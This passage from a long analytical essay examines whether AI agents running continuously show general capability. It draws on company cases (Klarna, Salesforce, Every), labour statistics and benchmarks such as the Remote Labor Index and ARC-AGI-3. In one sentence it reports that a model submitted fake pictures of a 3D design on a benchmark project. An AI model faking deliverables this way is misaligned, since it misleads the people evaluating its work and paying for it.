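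Klarna's own workforce has also shrunk, for reasons that are harder to separate. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 at the end of 2023 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive's report on the company's share-sale filing. The filing attributes the decline to both AI and a strategic decision to cut headcount. Siemiatkowski now says the workforce fell from 7,000 to 3,000. If the 7,000 counts the same kind of staff, about two-thirds of that fall came before the assistant's launch, and about 1,500 of the jobs had gone by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out.

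Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its headcount would fall from 3,000 to about 1,200 in four years. A fall to about 2,000 is a net loss of about 10% a year, so Klarna apparently expects to replace around half of the people who leave.

### What happened to quality

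In May 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Siemiatkowski as saying that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had led to "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting freelance support agents, including some of its own customers, to log in and work when they like. This was a smaller change than the retreat from AI that many headlines described, because the freelancers were meant to replace outsourced agents and the assistant kept the easy questions. By February 2026 Siemiatkowski was describing AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience".

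The admission and the 2024 satisfaction scores could both be accurate if the AI agent answered easier questions than people did. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.6 out of 5 on easy questions and 4.0 on hard ones. The company then gives all the easy questions to an AI agent, which scores 4.0 on them. The human agents now answer only hard questions, so they also average 4.0. The company can truthfully report that customers are equally satisfied with both, even though the AI scores 0.6 points lower than people did on easy questions. A fair test would randomly assign similar questions to the AI and to people.

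Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) show that revenue rose 27% from a year earlier while operating costs rose 16%, and attribute part of the difference to "AI-enabled productivity gains". Those costs include marketing and many other expenses as well as customer support, so the figures don't show how much AI changed the cost of support.

### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce, a business software company, sells a platform for AI agents called Agentforce and also uses it on its own help site, so the results it reports also serve as advertising. Agentforce went live on the site in October 2024, and by mid-2025, according to VentureBeat, it resolved 84% of customers' queries without human involvement. Yet the number of support cases had fallen by only 5%.

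In September 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the company's support staff had gone from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Salesforce then told journalists that it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments, which leaves more than 3,000 posts unexplained. A former employee publicly disputed Benioff's account and called the company's AI "not ready for primetime".

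*AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), a commentary based on Salesforce's experience, gives later figures. In just over a year, Agentforce handled 3 million conversations. Support cases fell by 8%, or about 170,000, and the company saved $100 million a year.

These figures imply one fewer case for every 18 conversations. That understates the effect, because Salesforce was gaining customers and would otherwise have had more cases. If cases would have grown by 10%, in line with the revenue growth Mitchell reports, Agentforce prevented about 380,000 of them, or one for every eight conversations. Even on that estimate, most conversations didn't replace a case, presumably because many customers would otherwise have searched the help pages or not asked at all. Multiplying the number of conversations by the cost of a human reply therefore greatly overstates the saving.

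The $100 million in savings is also small for 4,000 jobs. It comes to $25,000 per job, far less than a support engineer costs in the United States. Many of the jobs may have been in countries with lower wages, or Salesforce may have subtracted the cost of running Agentforce. Agentforce may also have been the reason for only some of the cuts.

More recent counts are hard to compare. Engage Evolution (2026) cites a Salesforce figure from 29 April of 2.6 million conversations, 63% of them resolved. A month later, *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) put the total at 4 million inquiries, including phone calls, which was twice as many as human agents handled. The resolution rate may have dropped from 84% to 63% because Agentforce took on harder questions, or because Salesforce changed what it counts as resolved.

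The same technology need not reduce employment. Mitchell notes that ServiceNow, a competitor, kept its headcount steady even though its AI agents deflected 75% of support queries. A company can use the time it saves to cut staff, to grow without hiring, or to give customers more help. March (2025), in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles*, cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that half of organisations planning to reduce customer service staff because of AI would abandon those plans.

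Some of Salesforce's agents do work that nobody did before. Ferrazzi and Smith describe one that writes to sales leads too unpromising for a salesperson to pursue. It contacted hundreds of thousands of them and influenced more than 3,200 potential sales, which is at most about 1.6% of the leads, assuming there were at least 200,000. Such an agent can pay for itself without taking over anyone's job, and it can work through a backlog of neglected leads at night.

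### Shipper's own company

Dan Shipper's company, Every, shows that a company can run agents everywhere without shrinking its workforce. *After Automation* describes Every's team of almost 30 people, which automates everything it can and still finds more human work than before. The company had four people when GPT-3 came out and is still hiring, according to its *AI & I*.

The essay gives unusually detailed customer service figures for Every, which uses a support agent called Fin. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin's maker for about $3.6 billion. In one week in May, Fin took part in 65% of Every's 202 support conversations and closed 81, or 40.1% of the total, without a human. If each of those 81 would have taken a person ten minutes, Fin saved 13.5 hours, about a third of a full-time job. Every still has a customer service manager, who now spends more time on difficult cases and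 on improving the support system. A company with 100 times as many conversations could have saved the work of about 34 full-time employees, so Every's small size partly explains why it had no job losses.

Shipper's explanation is that models train on work people have already finished, so they make existing skills easy to obtain. More people then attempt work they couldn't do before, as when Every's operations staff write code and its marketers design thumbnails. The results tend to look alike and need correction, which creates work for engineers and designers who can tell what a particular situation requires. The agents also need maintenance. Every first gave each employee a personal agent, but these deteriorated when their owners lost interest, so the company switched mostly to shared agents that a team of engineers maintains.

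Shipper cites proposed changes to OpenClaw's code as evidence of a surge in new work. Contributors submitted 12,430 between 1 April and 16 May 2026, while Kubernetes, a very popular open-source project, received 5,200 in all of 2022. At OpenClaw's rate of about 270 a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 45 hours a day, enough work for five or six full-time reviewers. But the extra code creates little human work if agents can review it well enough or the project ignores most proposals. Shipper's argument depends on people remaining better than agents at judging proposals, which he thinks they will because somebody must always decide what is worth doing now.

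Every's growth doesn't test this, because a successful start-up hires people with or without agents. Every might have needed 40 employees to do the same work without agents. It also makes money by selling AI products and writing about AI. Shipper limits the claim to expert work of the kind Every does.

Shipper expects demand for experts to continue even after agents run day and night, because people would still set the agents' goals. On this view, the definition of AGI could be met without a fall in employment, so steady employment figures are not evidence that it hasn't been.

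### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), a commentary written with the robotics executive Joe Mohen, gives a very different account. Cohen and Mohen had planned to hire several entry-level marketers at about $60,000 each. Instead, they hired one person, at a much higher salary, who uses agents to design marketing material and build analytics software. If "several" means four and the one hire earns $120,000, the company saves $120,000 a year in salaries and hires three fewer people.

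This is a single report from people with an interest in its conclusion. Cohen heads a firm called AI Economics, and the article argues against limiting employees' use of AI. They had no control group, so they can't show that the four juniors would have achieved less without agents. Another of their examples is easier to check. An agency quoted $60,000 for a website, and three employees with no experience built one in three days for a few hundred dollars in tokens. At $100 an hour, their 72 hours of work would cost $7,200, so the saving is large even if the agency's quote was high. In both examples, people worked with agents during the day, which is evidence of economic value but not of continuous deployment.

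The commentary is most useful for showing how agents can replace labour without anyone losing a job. The marketers never started work, and the agency lost a contract but may have kept its designers. Klarna stopped using outside human agents and lets its own staff shrink as people leave. Salesforce moved some support staff to other work. A count of layoffs misses all of these cases, and the loss of openings may fall mainly on young people looking for their first job.

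### Surveys of use and profit

Surveys cover more than the few companies that chose to publicise their results. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup surveys employees instead of businesses. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

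The two results are compatible. A small shop and a company with 50,000 employees each count as one business, and larger companies may be more likely to use AI. Gallup's 53% also includes people who use a chatbot three times a year, perhaps without telling their employer. Neither survey's headline figure separates chatbots from agents, or agents that run overnight from other agents. The 16% who use AI daily are probably the closest match to regular agent users, but they include people who only ask a chatbot for help with emails.

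Use also doesn't guarantee profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Any effect counts, however small, and the answers depend on whether managers can tell what caused a change in profit. Even so, if the rapid growth in agents' time horizons quickly made them profitable for new companies, the share should have risen. Companies that already reported an effect may have gained more, but the share wouldn't show this.

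### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the usual total. Goldman says AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but this doesn't make up for the layoffs for the people who lost their jobs, because few people move from work such as graphic design into construction trades.

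Employers choose what reason to give for layoffs, and they may have motives to overstate or understate the role of AI. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. A company that has replaced people with AI may avoid saying so, because customers dislike it. Siemiatkowski told the same podcast that Klarna's 2024 announcement had made people angry, and the company later changed its message to stress human contact. The 208,000 figure could therefore include layoffs that AI did not cause and leave out jobs that agents have taken over.

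National employment totals are too broad to show whether agents are putting people out of work. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, with hiring stalled. The country has roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives in a labour force of about 170 million. If agents put a tenth of them out of work and none found another job, unemployment would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The effects of interest rates or trade policy could easily hide a change of that size.

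A small total effect also has more than one possible cause. Suppose agents have reduced employment by 0.5% in some occupation. Perhaps 5% of employers use them and need 10% fewer people, or half of employers use them and need 1% fewer. In the first case, agents are powerful but adoption is slow, so much larger losses may follow. In the second, agents are already widespread but replace few workers. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring changes among employers that have used agents heavily for some time.

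### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

Economists can remove some of the influence of the wider economy by comparing occupations. If employment falls by 4% among support agents, whose work AI can do, and by 1% among nurses, whose work it mostly can't, the difference of three percentage points is an estimate of AI's effect. The estimate is right only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

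*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP. In the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service and software development, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. This fits the commentary by Cohen and Mohen, in which the missing jobs were junior ones. But technology companies had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and young employees are often the first to suffer when hiring slows. The study compares workers within the same firms to reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

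By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. It linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and the American study from 2025, so both mostly concern chatbots and early coding tools and can't show how the agents of late 2026 are affecting employment.

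### Night and shift work

All these employment figures combine day and night work, although using an agent to replace a post staffed around the clock eliminates more than four full-time jobs. The most direct evidence would be staff rotas from before and after an employer introduced an agent, or a drop in advertisements for night shifts compared with day shifts in the same occupation. Outsourcing would complicate even this comparison. If a company covers its nights through a contractor in another time zone, replacing the contractor with an agent would eliminate daytime jobs in that country and none in the company's own.

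The published cases suggest that much of the value of constant availability comes from service that companies did not offer before. Ferrazzi and Smith report that Salesforce now offers live chat in seven languages, which it had never done in its 27-year history. If nobody previously worked the night shift in those languages, the agents did not replace any workers on that shift.

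## Evidence that separates general from narrow capability

If agents replaced all night-shift workers, that would show that machines can do the work, but not that they are generally capable. Several industries already run narrow systems day and night, and each system does well only at the kind of task its engineers built it for. These systems show how much of Shipper's test a machine can pass without general capability.

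### Narrow systems that already run day and night

Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and programs trade on them at all hours. A trading program computes almost constantly because new prices keep arriving, and its owner leaves it on for as long as it makes money. In both respects, it fits Shipper's description better than most language-model agents do.

Stroke-alert software examines each new brain scan for signs of a blocked artery and notifies a specialist if it finds any. Hospitals keep it on because patients arrive at all hours and treatment works better the sooner it starts. If a hospital makes 20 scans a day and the software takes three minutes on each, its duty cycle is about 4%.

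Robotaxis are a harder case because companies such as Waymo carry passengers day and night with nobody at the wheel, and the cars meet situations that no engineer listed in advance. But this variety is all within one job, and the companies usually map and test a new city before they open there. It is also less clear that robotaxis cover their full cost than that trading programs do. Still, a robotaxi is reliable enough for people to trust it with their lives, and it contacts remote staff when it gets stuck. It therefore has, to a fair degree, two of Shipper's five abilities, reliability and proactive communication, so neither can separate a general agent from a narrow one.

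Narrow systems can't do the new jobs that people move into after their old ones are automated. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but couldn't do any of the other jobs they then trained for.

### How far a long run should change the estimate

Suppose an agent has run for a year, and someone wants to know whether it is general. The answer depends on how much more probable such a run is for a general agent than for a narrow one. This comparison is called the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds that the agent is general:

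odds after = odds before × (probability if general ÷ probability if narrow)

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The trading programs, stroke software and robotaxis show that narrow systems have a substantial probability of being deployed continuously.

Suppose that one agent in ten is general, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each month, owners keep 95% of general agents and 93% of narrow ones. After a year, 54% of the general agents and 42% of the narrow ones are still running, a ratio of 1.29. Suppose also that, with their scaffolds unchanged, general agents succeed at 80% of unfamiliar kinds of work and narrow ones at 20%.

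| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is general |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| Runs for a year | 1.29 | 13% |
| Succeeds at one unfamiliar kind of work | 4 | 31% |
| Succeeds at four of five unfamiliar kinds | 64 | 88% |
| Runs for a year and succeeds at four of five | 83 | 90% |

A year of running raises the estimate by less than three percentage points, while one success at unfamiliar work raises it by 21. A long run could also lower the estimate, because general agents may cost more and get riskier assignments, so owners may switch them off more often. If the two monthly rates were reversed, a year of running would lower the estimate to 8%.

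The ratio of 64 holds only if the five kinds of work are independent. If all five consist of reading and answering emails, a narrow email agent would pass them all, and together they would count for little more than one success. Selective reporting is also a danger. A narrow agent that tries 20 unfamiliar kinds of work succeeds at four on average, and a vendor could publish only those four.

### What "general" means

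The likelihood ratio requires a definition of generality that doesn't refer to deployment, or the argument would be circular. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

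V is the agent's expected score in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each score is multiplied by 2^−K before the scores are added, so simple environments count for more. With three environments of one, two and three bits, a specialist that scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.5, while an agent that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.525.

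Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal rather than a test. Ten more years of processing invoices would only give a more precise estimate of an invoice agent's V in one environment.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a practical test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human intelligence, and adapts the tests psychologists give people. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI.

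GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories, which matters for an agent meant to learn from months of experience. Notes saved by a scaffold can partly make up for this weakness, but Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the underlying ability without such workarounds.

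Averaging the ten scores can hide a severe weakness. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on memory averages 91%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats generality as sufficient ability in every area, and varies how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the same system 79% and gives GPT-5 zero, because a zero on any ability makes the whole product zero.

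Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from an existing theory, so a developer can't drop inconvenient ones after seeing the results. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth in this definition means covering many areas, not coping with new conditions. A system could do well in all ten areas and still fail when a supplier changes its ordering process. The definition also leaves open whether performing only when prompted is enough, and Shipper would not accept that it is.

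*AI Evaluation*, a 2014 review of how researchers test AI, explains why general capability is hard to measure. Testers use tasks to measure abilities. They can define a task exactly, but they have no clear definition of which tasks to use for a given ability. Deployment records add to the difficulty because they cover only the tasks that an owner chose to hand over.

The two kinds of result also don't predict each other well. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, because it measures what one educated person can do and leaves out specialised professional knowledge.

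### Breadth across real projects

The Remote Labor Index is the broadest test of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues built it from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in 23 categories including architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. On average, the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Individual evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

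The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, or 1.2%, so the agent succeeded mostly at cheaper work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17% and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

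Better models explain only part of the gain. By July, the scaffold included a second agent that acted as a client. It opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its competitors. But the same scaffold handled every kind of project, so the gain didn't depend on engineers building a new one for each trade. The evaluators keep 230 of the projects private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

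At $150 a project and a success rate of 16.1%, each accepted result could cost up to $932, more than the average professional charged. At the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, it would cost at most $363, excluding the cost of checking. A buyer can't skip the checking or leave it to another model. 新智元 reports that AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D design, which a judge could catch only by opening the design itself.

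A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence of growing breadth, but the overall rate doesn't show how evenly the successes are spread. An agent could complete 41% of the projects in every trade, or nearly all of them in some trades and none in others. In 2025 the successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting a long time for results.

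A low score would not prove that an agent is narrow. The projects come from many specialists, and almost no one could design a building, mix a soundtrack and program a game. The index therefore requires more breadth than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does.

新智元 also reports that, unlike in software, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for the agents. The break-even formula assumes longer tasks are harder, so it may not work for such projects.

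Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a smaller test on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean finishing 65% of the tasks, because a chart with the wrong data fails even if its layout is good. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the standard for an employee.

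### Unfamiliar rules and repeated questions

Freelance projects are varied, but models' training data includes material about most of the trades involved. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents on unfamiliar tasks. It puts an agent into small game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out what its actions do and how to win. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

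By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a scaffold adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard scaffold, so the two models' ranking depends on the scaffold.

The meaning of the 30-point gap depends on what the engineers changed. If the adapted scaffold only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, 100% is a fair measure of what the model can do. If it contains hints about the kind of puzzle, the engineers supplied some of the ability to adapt. The standard score is the safer measure of general capability because it shows what the model does without an adapted scaffold.

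Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar games, which makes its environments more familiar to the models. The launch-day scores, which were close to zero, were therefore the clearest measure of how models handled something new. The rise since then is impressive, but some of it may come from training on similar games.

An agent that runs all week also needs to get easy things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which takes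 16 correct answers.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be right. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. An owner can reduce the second kind of error, but not the first, by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

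These results are weaker evidence of narrowness than they seem, because people also make mistakes. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions (63%), whereas GPT-6.2 Astra gave four correct answers in a row 97.5% of the time. The choice of questions skews both figures somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and removed those that more than one of the four raters got wrong.

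The kinds of mistakes are more informative. People did best on questions about images and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning helped little with these questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of the model Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for complete families fell by 42 points in mathematics and symbol handling but by only 3 points in vision. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed. One would expect such errors from a system that relies on familiar examples, and they could do harm when a form changes after an agent has processed it 10,000 times.

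### Work that is hard to score

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures: a general capability index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each, the researchers fitted eight possible growth curves to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the following six months. All four measures use tasks with answers or products that someone can check fairly quickly, and progress may be slower on work that takes longer to check.

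Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit was a jump when reasoning models arrived in 2024, after which they improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. There was also little early data, which made a change harder to detect.

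The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning on far more problems than in fields where an expert must judge each result. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. If so, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is a poor guide to how soon agents will be able to handle the rest of a company's work.

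METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

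According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Perhaps METR's bar is lower than the level at which designs are actually useful, or the two statements refer to different sets of designs. Either way, models are improving at this work but are still worse at it than people.

Choosing what to research is another such task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers compared with high agreement. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would average 50% and usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores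 below chance on TASTE* reran the test in November 2026 and found that newer models did no better.

Performance can vary almost as much within a single company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software. Checking training runs is also the kind of coverage work that makes it sensible to run an agent all night, so someone who judged the agents by their overnight work alone would greatly overestimate how well they do other tasks.

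Progress may also be slower on real work than on benchmarks. Naam finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time in the company's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

### What to require of a deployed agent

An owner who has run an agent for months and kept good records could largely determine whether its capability is general or narrow. Six observations would be especially useful, but companies have published only fragments of the data they require.

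A varied mix of tasks is the most basic. A simple count of the kinds of work an agent does can mislead, because an agent may spend nearly all its time on one of them. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and one of their measures works here too:

effective number of kinds = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

An agent that does 90% of its work on invoices and 1% on each of ten other jobs has an effective number of jobs of 1.2. If it divided its work equally among all 11, the number would be 11. The shares should be based on successful work, measured by how long it would take a person. Running time would undercount the work of an agent that turns repeated tasks into ordinary programs. The main danger is that labels may separate jobs that take the same skill, such as "supplier emails" and "customer emails". Public usage data from AI companies combine many agents, so 1,000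 agents that each do a different job look as varied as one agent that does 1,000 jobs.

The owner can test whether an agent learns new tasks without a rebuilt scaffold by freezing the scaffold and introducing a new kind of work every month. The records should include success on the first and tenth attempts and the hours engineers spend helping. A new tool counts as learning only if the agent, rather than an engineer, writes it. The company's own procedures make better tests than ordinary tax forms, which would be common in the model's training data even if they were new to the owner. ARC-AGI-3 provides public data on games, and Mona's café permits are a single encouraging case. Engineers' hours per new task would be more useful than either, but companies rarely publish them.

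For long tasks, the owner should count interventions per 100 hours of human-equivalent work, grouped by task length. Rescues should count against the agent, but questions that only the owner can answer, such as which of two suppliers to prefer, should not. The count will be misleadingly low if nobody is watching, so someone also has to check a random sample of the results produced without intervention. If five of 20 such results are bad, the agent's real success rate on these tasks is about 75%, even if the intervention count is zero.

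Public data are best for interventions, because OpenAI reports its intervention rates, but the data don't yet support leaving agents unsupervised for long. An agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks would have only about a 0.2% chance of completing 24 hours of human work without help, or somewhat more if its successes cluster on the tasks that suit it.

It is much harder to measure whether an agent sets useful goals for itself. One way is to mix the agent's proposals with those of employees, hide who wrote them, and carry out a random sample of each. After six months, people who still don't know the source judge what each project was worth. Asking experts which proposals they like is quicker but less reliable, since experts can share a bias against unusual ideas. An agent can appear to set goals when it is only rewording its instructions. For example, if its owner asks for lower costs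 and it proposes a cheaper supplier, the goal came from the owner.

The available evidence on goal-setting is mostly unfavourable. Models do poorly on the two closest measures of it, TASTE and METR's task of designing new tests. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, but that could reflect company policy as well as the agents' limits, so it doesn't prove that agents would choose badly.

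Showing that an agent succeeds at work with slow feedback takes a long time. The agent has to record each decision and the result it expects in advance, and months later the owner compares the outcome with the results of people who had the same information. Because luck also affects outcomes, telling an agent that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses takes about 200 independent decisions, or almost four years at one a week. Running 200 copies at once is faster, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their decisions aren't independent. The Remote Labor Index excludes this kind of work, and simulated businesses such as AutoVend shorten the wait only by replacing the real world with a model of it.

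Finally, the owner should pay a price that covers the provider's costs, and should count human review as a cost. Outsiders can see list prices but seldom a provider's costs, so they can't always tell whether a price is subsidised. An overall profit can also hide losses on some kinds of work. If an agent makes $10,000 a month on invoices and loses $500 on each of ten other jobs, it still makes $5,000 overall, but the owner would earn more by using it only for invoices. Paying that price is therefore evidence of general economic value only if each kind of work pays for itself. OpenAI has published its researchers' bills at API prices, but not what each kind of work was worth.

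### Many narrow agents instead of one general agent

One could object that the distinction between general and narrow capability doesn't matter economically. A company with a narrow agent for every kind of task can replace as much labour as a company with one general agent. Employment figures would be the same, and so would profits if the two arrangements cost the same.

How much work narrow agents can automate depends on what each one costs to build. Suppose a narrow agent costs $50,000 and saves $80 for each hour of human work it replaces, so it pays for itself after replacing 625 hours. Suppose a large company has 1,000 kinds of task. The most common takes 100,000 hours a year, the second takes half as many, the third takes a third as many, and so on. Narrow agents would pay for themselves within a year on only the 160 most common kinds, but those make up 76% of all the hours. The company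 could therefore automate most of this work without a general agent.

The remaining 24% is spread over 840 kinds of task, each too rare to justify its own agent. A general agent would be useful here because it needs no development for each new kind. But this advantage disappears if ten companies with the same tasks share the cost of developing narrow agents, which could then cover every task. Each company would pay $5,000 per agent and need to save only 62.5 hours to justify the expense, and even the rarest task takes 100 hours a year.

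This is a good argument against using the amount of labour replaced as evidence of general capability. It also applies to the Remote Labor Index, since a large enough collection of narrow agents could complete all 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that automated all current remote work would probably have general cognitive skills, but only if it did so without overfitting to those particular jobs.

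The difference between general and narrow agents appears when the work changes. Suppose new kinds of task make up 10% of a company's work each year, and engineers need six months to build a narrow agent for each. If the new tasks all appear at the start of the year, people have to do them for the first six months, which amounts to 5% of the year's work. A general agent could start on them immediately.

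The gap narrows as new agents become faster to build. If a coding agent could build and test a new narrow agent in a day, without help from engineers, the delay would almost vanish. Narrow agents would still do all the daily work, but the system as a whole would handle unfamiliar tasks without people rebuilding it. Its general capability would lie in the coding agent, which might run for only a few hours a month.
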